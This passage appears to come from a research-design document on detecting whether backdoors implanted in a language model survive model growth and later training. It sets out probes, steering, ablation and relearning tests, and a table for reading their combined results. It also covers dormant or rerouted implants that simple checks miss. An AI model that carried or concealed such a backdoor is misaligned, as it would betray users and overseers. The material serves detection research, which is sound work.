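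**Timing.** Researchers should measure every model before growth, just after it, and at fixed points in later training, including the end of each stage. They have to run the re-elicitation tests on copies of the model, because the tests would otherwise put the implant back into the main run. It also helps to compare the checkpoint files themselves, since Xun found that a public set of Pythia checkpoints contained identical weights under different step numbers. A study that compared two such files would falsely conclude that the implant had persisted perfectly.

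Before looking at the trained models, researchers should choose the layers, the lifted probe, the steering strength and the relearning target. They should also fix the rule for setting the alarm threshold, but not its value, because training shifts the scores. Finally, they should choose one measure and one checkpoint for the main result, because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm.

An enlarged model that still shows the implanted behaviour can serve as a **known positive**. If the tests cannot detect the implant there, a negative result on another model is uninformative. *CleanScore* (2026), which tests whether models have trained on benchmark questions, deliberately exposed models to such questions and compared them with their unexposed parent models over four seeds. It also simulated its decision rule. In one scenario, the rule detected a planted advantage of 10 percentage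 points 97 per cent of the time with 900 control questions, but only 69 per cent of the time with 300. It almost always missed an advantage of 5 points.

*Agentic Backdoors* is the closest precedent for the design's schedule. It covers poisoned and clean models in three sizes, with three seeds and measurements after each training stage. Kapl and colleagues compared grown models with models that had full depth from the start, but without implants. The decoy parent, the combination of all six cells, and the table of results below are proposals.

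### Reading four measures together

The table covers the possible combinations of four measures in the enlarged implanted model. "Yes" means the result exceeds that of the enlarged clean control by a margin fixed in advance. The causal test uses the feature's old direction, carried over by the expansion map. If the behaviour still appears, researchers remove that direction and see whether the behaviour stops. If the behaviour has disappeared, they steer with the direction and see whether it returns. Savings, the reduction in relearning time, matter only when the behaviour has disappeared.

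| Behaviour | Frozen probe | Causal test | Savings | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | – | The implant survives and still uses its old direction |
| Yes | Yes | No | – | The implant survives, but copies or another route can carry it |
| Yes | No | Yes | – | The old direction still acts, but other activity now confuses the probe |
| Yes | No | No | – | The implant has moved or rotated, or the model has relearned it |
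| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | A dormant implant |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | A dormant implant whose return something blocks |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | A stored signal that later layers no longer use |
| No | Yes | No | No | A readable remnant, or a trace of the fine-tuning |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | The reply circuit remains, but the trigger no longer reaches it |
| No | No | Yes | No | Part of the reply circuit may remain |
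| No | No | No | Yes | An implant in a new form, or memory of the reply's format |
| No | No | No | No | No sign of survival |

When the behaviour persists but removing the old direction changes nothing, researchers should fit a new probe on the ablated activations. If the new probe can still detect the feature, the ablation was incomplete, and the feature should be removed from all the layers, experts or coordinates that descend from the original. If the probe fails and the behaviour continues, the model is probably using a route outside the layers the probe can read.

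Sometimes the probe works and relearning is fast, but steering has no effect. Training may have cut the link between the signal and the reply, which the re-elicitation test would quickly restore. Or the steering may have been too weak, or used the probe's weights instead of the difference between average activations. Steering the small parent with the same vector before growth would show whether the vector ever worked. If it did, researchers can repeat the steering during relearning. A direction that regains its effect as the behaviour returns was probably part of the original mechanism.

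A positive probe on its own is much weaker evidence. Suppose the frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.91 on the implanted descendant and 0.58 on the clean control, but steering works equally well in both models and savings are close to zero. The implanted model has kept something the control never had, but this could be just a better detector for the trigger. Running the probe on the descendant of a decoy parent, trained on the same trigger with ordinary replies, would help settle this. If the AUROC there is also about 0.9, the probe has not detected the implant.

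The trigger might also have acquired a new effect. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models a second backdoor after the first and classified the outcomes by score. The first backdoor persisted if its score stayed above 15. If its score was 15 or less, but the old trigger now set off the second backdoor's action with a score above 15, the first backdoor counted as rerouted. It counted as erased if the original behaviour scored 5 or less and there was no rerouting. All other outcomes counted as partial. A researcher who measured only the original behaviour would mistake rerouting for erasure, although the trigger still changed what the model did. Reading a sample of the replies to triggered prompts would reveal the rerouting.

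Steering can sometimes produce a backdoor's reply when the trigger no longer does, because one part of the backdoor detects the trigger and another produces the reply. Later training could destroy the first part and leave the second. Researchers can test this by recording the small parent's activations on triggered prompts, converting them with the expansion map, and inserting them into the descendant. If the reply appears, but doesn't appear when they do the same to the clean control, the second part has survived. This test works best soon after growth, while the map is still accurate.

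When all four measures are negative, the known positive determines what the result can rule out. If the same tests found an implant active in 10 per cent of replies but missed one active in 2 per cent, the experiment can rule out a surviving implant as strong as the first but not one as weak as the second. It also cannot rule out an implant in a form that none of the tests can detect, which is a good reason to keep the checkpoints for later tools.
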